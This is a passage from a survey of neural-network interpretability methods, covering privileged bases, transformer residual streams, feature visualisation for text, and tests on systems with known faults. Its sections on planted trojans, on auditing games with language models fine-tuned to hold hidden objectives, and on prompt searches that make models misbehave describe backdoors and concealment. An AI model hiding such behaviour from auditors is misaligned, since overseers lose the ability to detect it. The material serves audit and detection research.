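| Attribution by gradient | Gradients that predict the effect of realistic changes | Partly | Partly |
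| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Activations that are never negative | Yes | Mostly no |
| Reading single units | Units that the architecture makes special | Yes | Yes for MLP neurons, mostly no elsewhere |

Collecting dataset examples is the least demanding method, and people also understand its results best. NMF is sometimes easy to adapt. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth version of the rectified linear function whose output never falls below about −0.17, so an analyst can set the negative values to zero and lose little. Where activations are often strongly negative, the analyst can split each number into a positive and a negative part, so that 3 becomes (3, 0) and −2 becomes (0, 2). This lets NMF run, but it doubles the number of columns in the table, and NMF treats the two parts as if they came from different neurons.

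### Repairs and settings in the early work

The 2018 diagrams needed a fix specific to InceptionV1. The network shrinks its block of activations with max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small window and discards the others. If a window contains the activations 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, the output is 5, so the gradient is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the other three. If the second activation rises to 5.1, its gradient becomes 1 and the first activation's gradient drops to 0. Two nearly identical photographs can therefore produce very different attributions.

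For its attributions by position, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* replaced this rule with one that shares the gradient in proportion to the activations. In the example, the shares are 0.46, 0.45, 0.09 and 0, and they barely change when the second activation overtakes the first. But the result is no longer the network's real gradient, so activation times gradient gives credits that add up to about 4.6 instead of the window's output of 5. The change makes the maps easier to read but somewhat less accurate, and it has no use in a network without max pooling.

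The noise also appears with vision transformers, which don't use max pooling. When Fel and colleagues applied the 2017 Fourier method to these models, the images had far too much fine detail.

Nguyen and colleagues report that activation maximisation also needs new settings for networks of different depths, and that a learned generator may work better for one network than another. This is a reasonable concern about DGN-AM, whose generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from CaffeNet's activations. If it produces clear images for CaffeNet and muddled ones for another network, that network may have learned less, or the generator may suit it less well.

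The same generator did produce recognisable images for a network trained to classify scenes and for another that classified videos. This shows that it can work with networks trained on different data. The results are weaker evidence that it works with different architectures, because the scene network whose hidden neurons the researchers examined was another CaffeNet.

The claim in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that its abstractions apply to networks in other domains can still be true, because every network has activations, and an analyst can always ask what causes them and what they affect. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) similarly states that activation maximisation works on any network whose gradients can be computed. But a procedure may run on a network without finding anything meaningful if the units it examines are arbitrary.

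### Rotating a layer without changing its output

Suppose a layer has two neurons and no activation function. One neuron has the value 1 for a photograph of a cat and 0 for a car, and the other does the reverse. The next layer computes

output = 3 × cat − 2 × car.

Now rotate the activation space by 45 degrees. The two new neurons are

m₁ = (cat + car)/√2 and m₂ = (car − cat)/√2.

To undo the rotation, the next layer needs the weights 0.71 for m₁ and −3.54 for m₂. The output is then the same for every photograph:

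| Photograph | Cat neuron | Car neuron | m₁ | m₂ | Output of either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 3 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −2 |

The two networks produce the same outputs, and nothing in training favours either one, but an analyst would describe their neurons very differently. The original has a cat neuron and a car neuron. In the rotated version, m₁ responds equally to cats and cars, so an analyst who collected the photographs that activate it most would call it polysemantic.

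The rotation also changes the attributions. For the photograph of a cat, activation times gradient credits the cat neuron with 3 and the car neuron with 0 before the rotation, and m₁ with 0.5 and m₂ with 2.5 after it. The total is still 3, but its division between neurons depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids this problem because its components rotate with the activations, so they describe the same patterns in both versions.

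A rectified linear function after the layer prevents this free rotation. For the photograph of a cat, m₂ is −0.71, which the function turns into 0. The output is then 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 instead of 3, and changing the next layer's weights can't restore the original behaviour for every photograph. An engineer could still reorder the neurons, or double one neuron's activation and halve the weights applied to it, but neither change would mix cats and cars in one neuron.

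In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. Something in the architecture, usually an activation function, makes those axes different from other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Their examples are the neurons of convolutional networks and of a transformer's MLP layers. They argue that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for that case.

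Even in a layer with a privileged basis, a feature may not have its own neuron. One channel in such a layer of InceptionV1 is polysemantic, responding to cats, foxes and cars, and superposition could explain why.

### The residual stream

Most of the information in a transformer passes through the residual stream, a vector with no activation function. An attention or MLP layer reads the vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix, computes a result, and adds that result back to the vector. Because the reading and writing are both linear, an engineer can rotate the vector by adjusting every matrix that writes to it and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it.

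The one complication is normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers before it enters a layer. The standard version treats the individual numbers, or coordinates, slightly differently from other directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) therefore replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, which didn't make the model any worse. Rotating the trained model at random then changed its error on new text only slightly, by much less than the error varied between models trained from different random starting points.

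Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out, although in theory none should. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues later found the same kind of outlier in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had values above 6 or below −6.

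They also used a more general measure called kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. If the features pointed in random directions, the coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured value was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, which showed that something had aligned the activations with the coordinates.

To find the cause, the researchers trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream. The alignment therefore seems to be an unnecessary side effect of training.

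The researchers suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinates differently from other directions. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this with a much smaller model of 12 million weights, which had no privileged residual stream when trained with a simpler algorithm.

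An outlier is not necessarily a feature that someone could name. Analysts still mostly look for directions in the residual stream instead of reading its coordinates one by one, and sparse autoencoders are one way to find those directions.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Pixels can still change gradually, so the principle of activation maximisation is unchanged. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tried it on several parts of ViT-B16, a 12-block model.

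They maximised one entry of the activations, summed over all patches, which is the counterpart of a channel in InceptionV1. They regularised with total variation, random shifts of up to 32 pixels, random colour changes, and noise that faded out over 400 steps. The general recipe is the same as for convolutional networks, but the details differ.

In vision transformers, visualising the MLP neurons gave recognisable images, but visualising the queries, keys and values of self-attention gave high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. The values carry the information that one patch takes from another.

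Ghiasi and colleagues think the reason is that more features have to share each number in the queries, keys and values. Each patch has 768 numbers for each of these but 3,072 MLP neurons. The rotation example suggests another explanation. Within one attention head, rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change how well they match, so their coordinates have no special role. The MLP neurons, however, pass through GELU, which gives them a privileged basis. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the layers that failed were both smaller and free to rotate.

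The method also worked on the MLP neurons of other designs, and the researchers show results for 38 models in total. Early layers responded to edges and textures and later ones to objects, as in convolutional networks. But an analyst needs more than recognisable images, and participants in Fel and colleagues' study found a vision transformer harder to understand than convolutional networks.

Heatmaps that show activation by position are easier to interpret in a convolutional network than in a vision transformer. A convolutional detector takes input from a limited area of the image, so its activation at the top left must come from somewhere near the top left. In a vision transformer, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer onward. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced ViT, reports that the model learns which patches are near each other, including their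 rows and columns, but nothing forces information about a patch to remain at that patch.

In practice, it mostly stays there. One feature in layer 5 seems to detect gravel. On a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it fired on nearly all the stony patches but not on the lizard. Ghiasi and colleagues found this kind of match in every layer except the last, where activations spread fairly evenly across the image.

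One test of the last layer took the part of the model that assigns the label, which normally reads a special summary position, and applied it to single patches instead. It was still right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the normal model. So by the last layer, almost any patch contains enough information to label the whole photograph, and a heatmap of that layer wouldn't show where anything was.

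The images from vision transformers also seemed to have better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, so Ghiasi and colleagues covered the main object in each photograph and tested whether the networks could still identify it from the background. The correct label was among ViT-B16's top five guesses for about 32% of photographs, compared with 19% for ResNet-50. The old method had suggested a hypothesis about a new kind of network, and a separate test supported it.

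### Text has no small steps

An image is still valid after a pixel is brightened slightly, but text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "car". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise a neuron's activation, but following it almost always leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

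One option is to allow inputs that no text could produce. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They optimised a separate input for each of 924 randomly chosen units and compared it with the single word that activated the unit most.

The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best words reached only 1.3. The optimised inputs were also unlike any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.12, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. By comparison, the similarity is 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the units, the word nearest the optimised input wasn't the one that activated the unit most.

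Baeumel and colleagues conclude that describing a unit by a word misses about 97% of what it can do. That is probably too strong, because they used no regulariser and BERT never receives inputs like these. An activation of 42.5 may therefore be as poor a guide to BERT's normal behaviour as a noisy "bell pepper" image is to CaffeNet's. The comparison also used only isolated words, and a word in a suitable sentence might activate a unit more strongly.

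The choice of units also matters. Baeumel and colleagues examined the 768 outputs of the last linear layer in each block, which go into the residual stream without passing through an activation function. These units differ from the MLP neurons that gave clear images in vision transformers. The researchers had to optimise an input for 250 to 450 units at once before it came close to a word. This would be expected if words correspond to directions spread across many units, although the researchers had made success more likely by choosing the units that the word activated most.

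Another option is to search for an input made of real tokens. *ContextBench* (2025) describes early attempts that let the input pass through mixtures of words before settling on one, with partial success on small models. A later method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the gradient only to suggest token swaps, then tries them and keeps the best. Researchers developed it to find prompts that make a model misbehave. The prompts it finds produce strong activations, but they are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

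*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended this search to prefer readable text. Its method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, keeps a range of prompts, from very fluent to very activating, rather than a single best one. It drops any prompt that another beats on both counts. Suppose three prompts have activation 4 and fluency 9, activation 6 and fluency 7, and activation 5 and fluency 6. The method drops the third, because the second scores higher on both, and leaves the analyst to compare the other two.

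The method works for neurons, for the model's output scores and for arbitrary directions, so it also suits the residual stream. It can produce prompts slightly unlike ordinary text, so it can help find behaviour that a dataset would miss.

Fluency plays the same part here as smoothness does in images, and it raises the same doubts. *ADAPT* (2026) tests it with a loss that the computer tries to make as small as possible:

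loss = −activation + λ × (average surprise at each token)

Surprise is high when a language model gives the next token a low probability. A larger λ pushes the search harder towards ordinary text. This made the search worse across the whole set of features, though it might have been expected to help by keeping the search out of regions full of gibberish.

This suggests that regularisers that work for images may not suit text. Three people, including one of the paper's authors, also rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features revealed a pattern. The ratings favoured the paper's own search method, though 60 features is a small sample.

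### The BERT illusion

Dataset examples avoid the problem of small steps, because the analyst only has to collect sentences that activate a unit strongly. But it is hard to know whether the pattern in those sentences holds anywhere else. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* gives neuron 221 as an example.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed different patterns in different collections of text, even though the model was the same. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. An analyst could easily have looked only at the Quora questions and missed the other patterns.

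To measure how often this kind of pattern appears, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

The last figure shows that the patterns were real. But neurons showed patterns no more often than random directions did, so finding a pattern in a neuron was no evidence that the model used that neuron for anything in particular. The samples were small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions.

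Much of the illusion comes from how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Sentences with similar content lie near one another, and the four text collections in the study occupy mostly separate regions. For any direction in the space, the sentences from one collection that lie furthest along it come from the same edge of that collection's region, so they are neighbours and probably share a theme. In another collection, the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different part of the space and share a different theme.

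Some directions do have a meaning that carries over between collections. The researchers checked whether words became steadily more or less common along each neuron's direction. About 6% of word-neuron pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia-based collections, compared with about 3% expected if the two collections were unrelated. However, looking at the top ten sentences from one collection won't identify which directions have a meaning that carries over.

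The architecture also matters here, because the "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at a special position used to summarise the sentence. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, after normalisation, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. In GoogLeNet, where a rectified linear function follows each weighted sum, *Feature Visualization* found that neurons seemed interpretable more often than random directions did.

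The two studies used different methods, so this is only suggestive. The illusion is good evidence against interpreting BERT's coordinates one at a time and against relying on a single collection of text, but it doesn't show that a transformer's MLP neurons are equally arbitrary.

### Attribution through attention

Attribution can be applied to transformers because it doesn't need a grid or a continuous input, but self-attention makes credit harder to divide. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of attribution methods that start with the output score and pass it back one layer at a time. In a typical rule, each neuron divides the credit it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron's value of 3, the first gets two thirds of the credit and the second gets one third.

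Self-attention multiplies a value from another word by a weight that determines how much of that value to take, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the word contributes 2. Activation times gradient attributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, for a total of 4, twice the actual contribution.

A relevance rule for attention has to resolve this double counting. It could give all the credit to the value, which keeps the total correct but doesn't explain why that word received its attention weight. The attribution graphs for Claude models have the same limit because they hold the attention patterns fixed. The rule could also split the credit equally between the value and the attention weight, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do if the baseline for both is zero. But attention weights always add up to 1, so setting one to zero raises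 others, and the baseline may describe a state the network can't reach.

In 2021, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf produced relevance maps for vision transformers, in work that Ghiasi and colleagues cite. The maps resemble saliency maps and need the same checks.

### Recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary, called the state, from each step to the next. The video and captioning networks that Nguyen and colleagues discuss combined a convolutional network with a recurrent one. Activation maximisation worked well enough on them to expose the missing order of events and the bird that wasn't there, with the gradient passing back through the recurrent part to the pixels. But both networks took images as input, so they don't test the method on text input.

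Whether an analyst can read the units of the state depends on how the network updates it. Traditional recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, which gives the state a privileged basis. State-space models, a newer family that some language models use, update the state linearly:

new state = A × old state + B × input, and output = C × new state.

If A, B and C are unconstrained matrices, one can rotate the state and adjust all three without changing the output. The individual numbers then have no more meaning than the coordinates of a residual stream.

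Many practical versions restrict A so that each number in the state fades at its own rate. If one number keeps 99% of its value at each step and another keeps 50%, about 90% of the first remains after ten steps, but only 0.1% of the second. The two numbers have distinct roles because a rotation would mix the long memory with the short one and break the restriction. If they faded at the same rate, they could again be rotated freely. An analyst could learn this from the equations without looking at any examples.

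### The return to neurons in language models

The distinction between neurons and coordinates helps explain why some recent work has gone back to neurons in language models. A transformer's MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so the disappointing results for BERT's coordinates don't rule out using these neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that they can serve as the parts of a circuit without a new dictionary of features.

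Its neuron descriptions treat positive and negative activations separately, much like the split that lets NMF handle negative numbers. One neuron in layer 31 activates positively on the word "applications", among other things, and negatively on conjunctions, especially "but". An analyst who looked only at the strongest positive activations, as is usual with InceptionV1, would miss the neuron's response to conjunctions.

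Judging by their descriptions, these neurons are also much harder to interpret than a curve detector. One side of one neuron responds to "tokens indicating identity or action", a description that would be difficult to turn into a precise prediction.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) starts instead from a neuron's weights, which it separates into components called vocabulary channels. These are unrelated to the channels of a convolutional network, and each has a ranked list of associated tokens. A language model describes each channel from its tokens and from texts that activate it, then combines these descriptions into one for the neuron. The method can thus list the meanings of a polysemantic neuron separately.

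This method depends on the model's architecture more than the older methods do. It needs weights that an analyst can compare directly with a vocabulary, as in a language model, where the MLP layers and the output layer use the same residual stream. InceptionV1 has no vocabulary, only the names of its 1,000 classes, so an analyst couldn't use the method to describe a curve detector.

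## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Suppose a network labels a photograph "Labrador retriever", its floppy-ear channel is active with a high attribution score, and the heatmap covers the dog's ears. The ears may have produced the label, or the collar may have mattered more, and the channel's score may be high only because of how the formula divides credit. Nobody designed the network's inner workings, so an analyst has no correct answer to check an explanation against. Randomised-weight checks can expose a method that ignores what the network has learned, but they can't show whether a plausible explanation is true.

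Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the methods on a system they already understand. It can be a machine that people designed or an ordinary network with a planted fault, such as the one in which Nguyen and colleagues swapped the colour channels.

### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation tracks all 3,510 of the chip's main transistors, which act as switches. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

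Engineers can describe this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and activates the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. At each level, an engineer can state how the outputs depend on the inputs. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would produce such a description.

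To find out what single transistors respond to, Jonas and Kording plotted how often each one switched on against the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five they illustrated had no direct role in setting the brightness, and they suspect that the pattern reflects differences between stages of the game. For example, a transistor that helps add numbers might switch on more often during a bright title screen than during a dark pause, and would then look like a brightness detector.

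They also disabled the transistors one at a time, the chip equivalent of ablation, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two games needed and 186 that only one game needed. Disabling any of the others made no difference. A transistor that only one game needed still does a simple job, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for only that game, so it would be wrong to label one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

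Jonas and Kording used NMF, a dimensionality reduction method, to describe the chip's activity during Space Invaders with six groups of transistors. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the groups with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some groups matched the clock, which keeps the chip's parts in step, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information. Without the list of known signals, an analyst would also have had to guess what each group meant.

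Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own comparison. Brains evolved, while a small team designed the 6502, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. The simulation covered only ten seconds of each game, which left many of the chip's abilities out of the data. Disabling transistors might also have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

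The chip also differs from artificial networks in that its transistors carry out whatever program is in memory, so there is little reason for any of them to correspond to things on the screen. An image classifier has no separate program, and training shapes its neurons for one task. Work on curve detectors shows that studying what a neuron responds to can succeed in such networks. The chip is therefore weak evidence about how often the methods fail on neural networks, but better evidence that an analyst can get neat tuning curves, ablations with dramatic effects and recognisable groups without understanding the system.

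### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

Planting a fault in an image classifier makes the test much more like an analyst's normal work. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, and when shown backgrounds without any animal, it chose the matching label 97% of the time.

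The researchers then tested whether saliency maps revealed the fault. They compared each map with an ideal one that attributes the prediction entirely to the background, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of the gradient, scored below 0.1. When the researchers used a more lenient ideal, based partly on each method's own map of the background without an animal, every method scored at least 0.78 and the two gradient variants scored highest. The stricter score is probably the better guide, because a method can do well on the lenient one just by being consistent.

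Highlighting the right region was not enough to make people reject the network. Fifty-four participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
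|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image. When participants saw integrated gradients maps, they gave the network that relied on backgrounds the same median rating as the one with no fault. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty network didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway.

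Participants did reject the network trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The maps would have given them little help. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in the bird and dog network and compared the maps for the mislabelled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This may not be entirely a failure of the maps. They show which parts of an image the network relies on, but not why it treats those parts as evidence for a particular label, and a network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still be relying on the dog.

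Researchers who test a method on a known fault know what to look for, but an analyst usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the fault is unknown. In one case, they added a hospital's text tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could recognise this age group from the tag. In others, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to that signal.

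An analyst who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On such images, the maps didn't reliably distinguish faulty networks from sound ones. On X-rays with the tag, the maps could also make a sound network appear to rely on it. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped participants who hadn't been warned about possible faults.

Even among participants who had been warned, the researchers found evidence that only concept activation worked, and only for visible signals. This method measures how sensitive a class score is to a direction in activation space that represents a concept. The analyst has to choose the concept, so the method can confirm a suspicion about a hospital tag but can't find a signal the analyst doesn't already suspect.

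### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults known as trojans in a ResNet50 and asked people to identify them rather than just rate the network. Each trojan makes the network output a particular wrong label when an image contains a certain trigger.

Four of the triggers were small patches. For example, a smiley face made the network label any image "bullfrog", and a strawberry made it label a red wolf "goose". Another four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which produced the label "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects, so the network might label a photograph that happened to contain a fork "cicada". The patches worked on 92–98% of images, the styles on 82–100% and the objects on 31–43%. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage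 points, so an ordinary accuracy test might not have raised suspicion.

The researchers made the test easier for attribution methods by using images that already contained a patch. They measured how closely each method's map matched the area of the patch, and compared the results with those of an edge detector that does not use the network. Only one of the 16 methods, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how the output changes. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients did not. The measure may be somewhat harsh, because a network could recognise a smiley face by its eyes alone, and an accurate map would then match only part of the patch.

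The nine methods that synthesise or search for images had a harder task because they had no examples of the triggers. Two variants used the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, and two used a small network (a CPPN) to draw the image. In each pair, one variant visualised the output neuron for the wrong label and the other visualised hidden neurons. To choose the hidden neurons, the researchers doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that most raised the score for the wrong label. An analyst would combine attribution with activation visualisation in much the same way.

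The other five methods look for something that changes the label when it appears in an image:

- TABOR, an earlier tool for finding trojans, reconstructs the trigger while penalising reconstructions that are too large.
- Adversarial patches are synthetic patches that the computer optimises, pixel by pixel, to produce the wrong label wherever they appear in a photograph.
- Two methods make such patches with an image generator. One adjusts the generator's activations, and the other retrains the generator.
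- SNAFUE searches a large collection of real image patches for ones that activate the network in much the same way as successful synthetic patches.

For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people tested each method, and another group saw the images from all nine. Guessing would give 12.5%. The table shows the average percentage of participants who chose correctly:

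| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, hidden neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| CPPN, hidden neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
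| Adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People who saw images from the Fourier method did no better than guessing. With the CPPN method, images of hidden neurons were less helpful than images of the output neuron. One reason may be that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so images of ten separate neurons mostly show distractions.

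Results for individual triggers varied widely. With the adjusted generator, 98% of people identified the fork, but with the retrained generator only 1% did, which is far below chance, so the images must have led people to a wrong answer. Showing people the images from all nine methods reduced this risk, although the overall score of 49% isn't clearly better than the best single method's 47%. Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, which did worse overall.

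In a later competition, one team reported that maximising a class's output neuron tended to hide trojans behind the stronger, natural features of the class (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). An image optimised for "cicada" may therefore show a cicada but not the fork that acts as the trigger. The team changed its objective to reduce this problem, but the natural features still tended to dominate.

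Entrants in the competition could also use any method to look for four secret triggers in the same network: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four. One used an improved version of the retrained generator, which also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. The other tested how sensitive the network was to a long list of concepts. However, both methods compared the network with an ordinary one without the trojans, and an analyst looking for a natural fault doesn't have a fault-free copy.

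### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that planted triggers may be much easier to find than the faults engineers face in practice, because planting tends to create an unusually strong association. Their own experiments with SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 support this, although the method did find some natural faults. For example, a picture of a cat could make the network label a photocopier "printer", and pictures of young children could make it label a tandem bicycle "tricycle".

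Those mistakes involve classes that are already similar. When the researchers looked for natural patches that would make the network label clothing as traffic lights, fire engines or other traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs. The planted patches worked on more than 90% of images, even though the links between triggers and labels were arbitrary.

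But arbitrary links can also be harder to guess. An analyst who knows that wolves often appear in snow might suspect a wolf classifier of relying on snow before looking at any neuron, but would have no similar reason to suspect a link between forks and cicadas. The survey also made the task easier by telling people that there was something to find and listing eight possible answers, so a low score is stronger evidence against a method than a high score is in its favour.

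### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers test interpretability tools for language models in a similar way, using auditing games. In the most common version, they fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as pursuing a secret objective, and an auditor tries to identify that behaviour. They judge a tool by its uplift, which is how much better the auditor does with the tool than without it.

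Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, state that three kinds of tool had clearly helped in earlier auditing games: sparse autoencoders with written descriptions of their features; activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary words. However, results from such games can vary a lot with how researchers trained the target model.

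Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the same tools would help with behaviours that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Researchers can therefore know the effect of an edit without planting a behaviour.

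A second agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15. The agent could use one of the tools up to five times for each claim, but none of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The researchers got the same result with two target models and with predictors from three companies' model families. Having another model spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool made no difference.

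The task also changed, so these results don't show that the tools work only on planted behaviours. In an auditing game, the auditor has to come up with the right hypothesis, whereas the agent here was given one and only had to judge it. A tool that is good at suggesting where to look might therefore provide no uplift. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change a model's activations, since an agent could have used them to approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

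The failures do have something in common with the limits of activation visualisation. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the concept the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In the random-number example, an agent might learn that the model was representing "maximum", "minimum" and a range of values, and still have to guess whether the names had caused the mistake.

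## Handing the analyst's work to other models

The tools in Karvonen and colleagues' test all describe activations in words, which people used to do by looking at pictures or passages of text. Researchers have been trying to automate this work since at least 2017. Their methods differ mainly in what input they give the machine and how they score its output.

### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

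Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human reader with a large collection of labelled images. People had already marked where 584 kinds of object and 234 object parts, among other things, appeared in these images. The collection also had labels for scenes, materials, textures and colours.

For each channel of a convolutional network, the program finds the activation that only 0.5% of positions exceed. It enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the image, keeps the regions above that threshold, and compares them with the regions marked for each concept:

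score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

Suppose that, over the whole collection, a channel highlights 100 pixels, people marked 200 as "dog", and 60 are in both. The score is 60/240 = 0.25. The program labels the channel with its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

The 0.04 threshold is low. If the channel's highlighted region and the concept's region each have 100 pixels and share only eight, the score is 8/192, or just over 0.04, although 92% of what the channel highlights is something else. But the threshold can also be too high for common concepts. A channel highlights only about 0.5% of the total area, so a perfect detector of a colour that covered 20% of all pixels would score about 0.025 and get no label. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many detectors they find but not how networks rank.

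Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether each label described most of a channel's 15 strongest image patches. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the program's, because the program's image collection had few labels for simple patterns. The researchers acknowledge that a channel will score as uninterpretable if it detects something outside the collection, even if a person can clearly see what it detects.

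A program's main advantage is that it can repeat the same measurement under many conditions. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. This is good evidence that the neurons in that layer are more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

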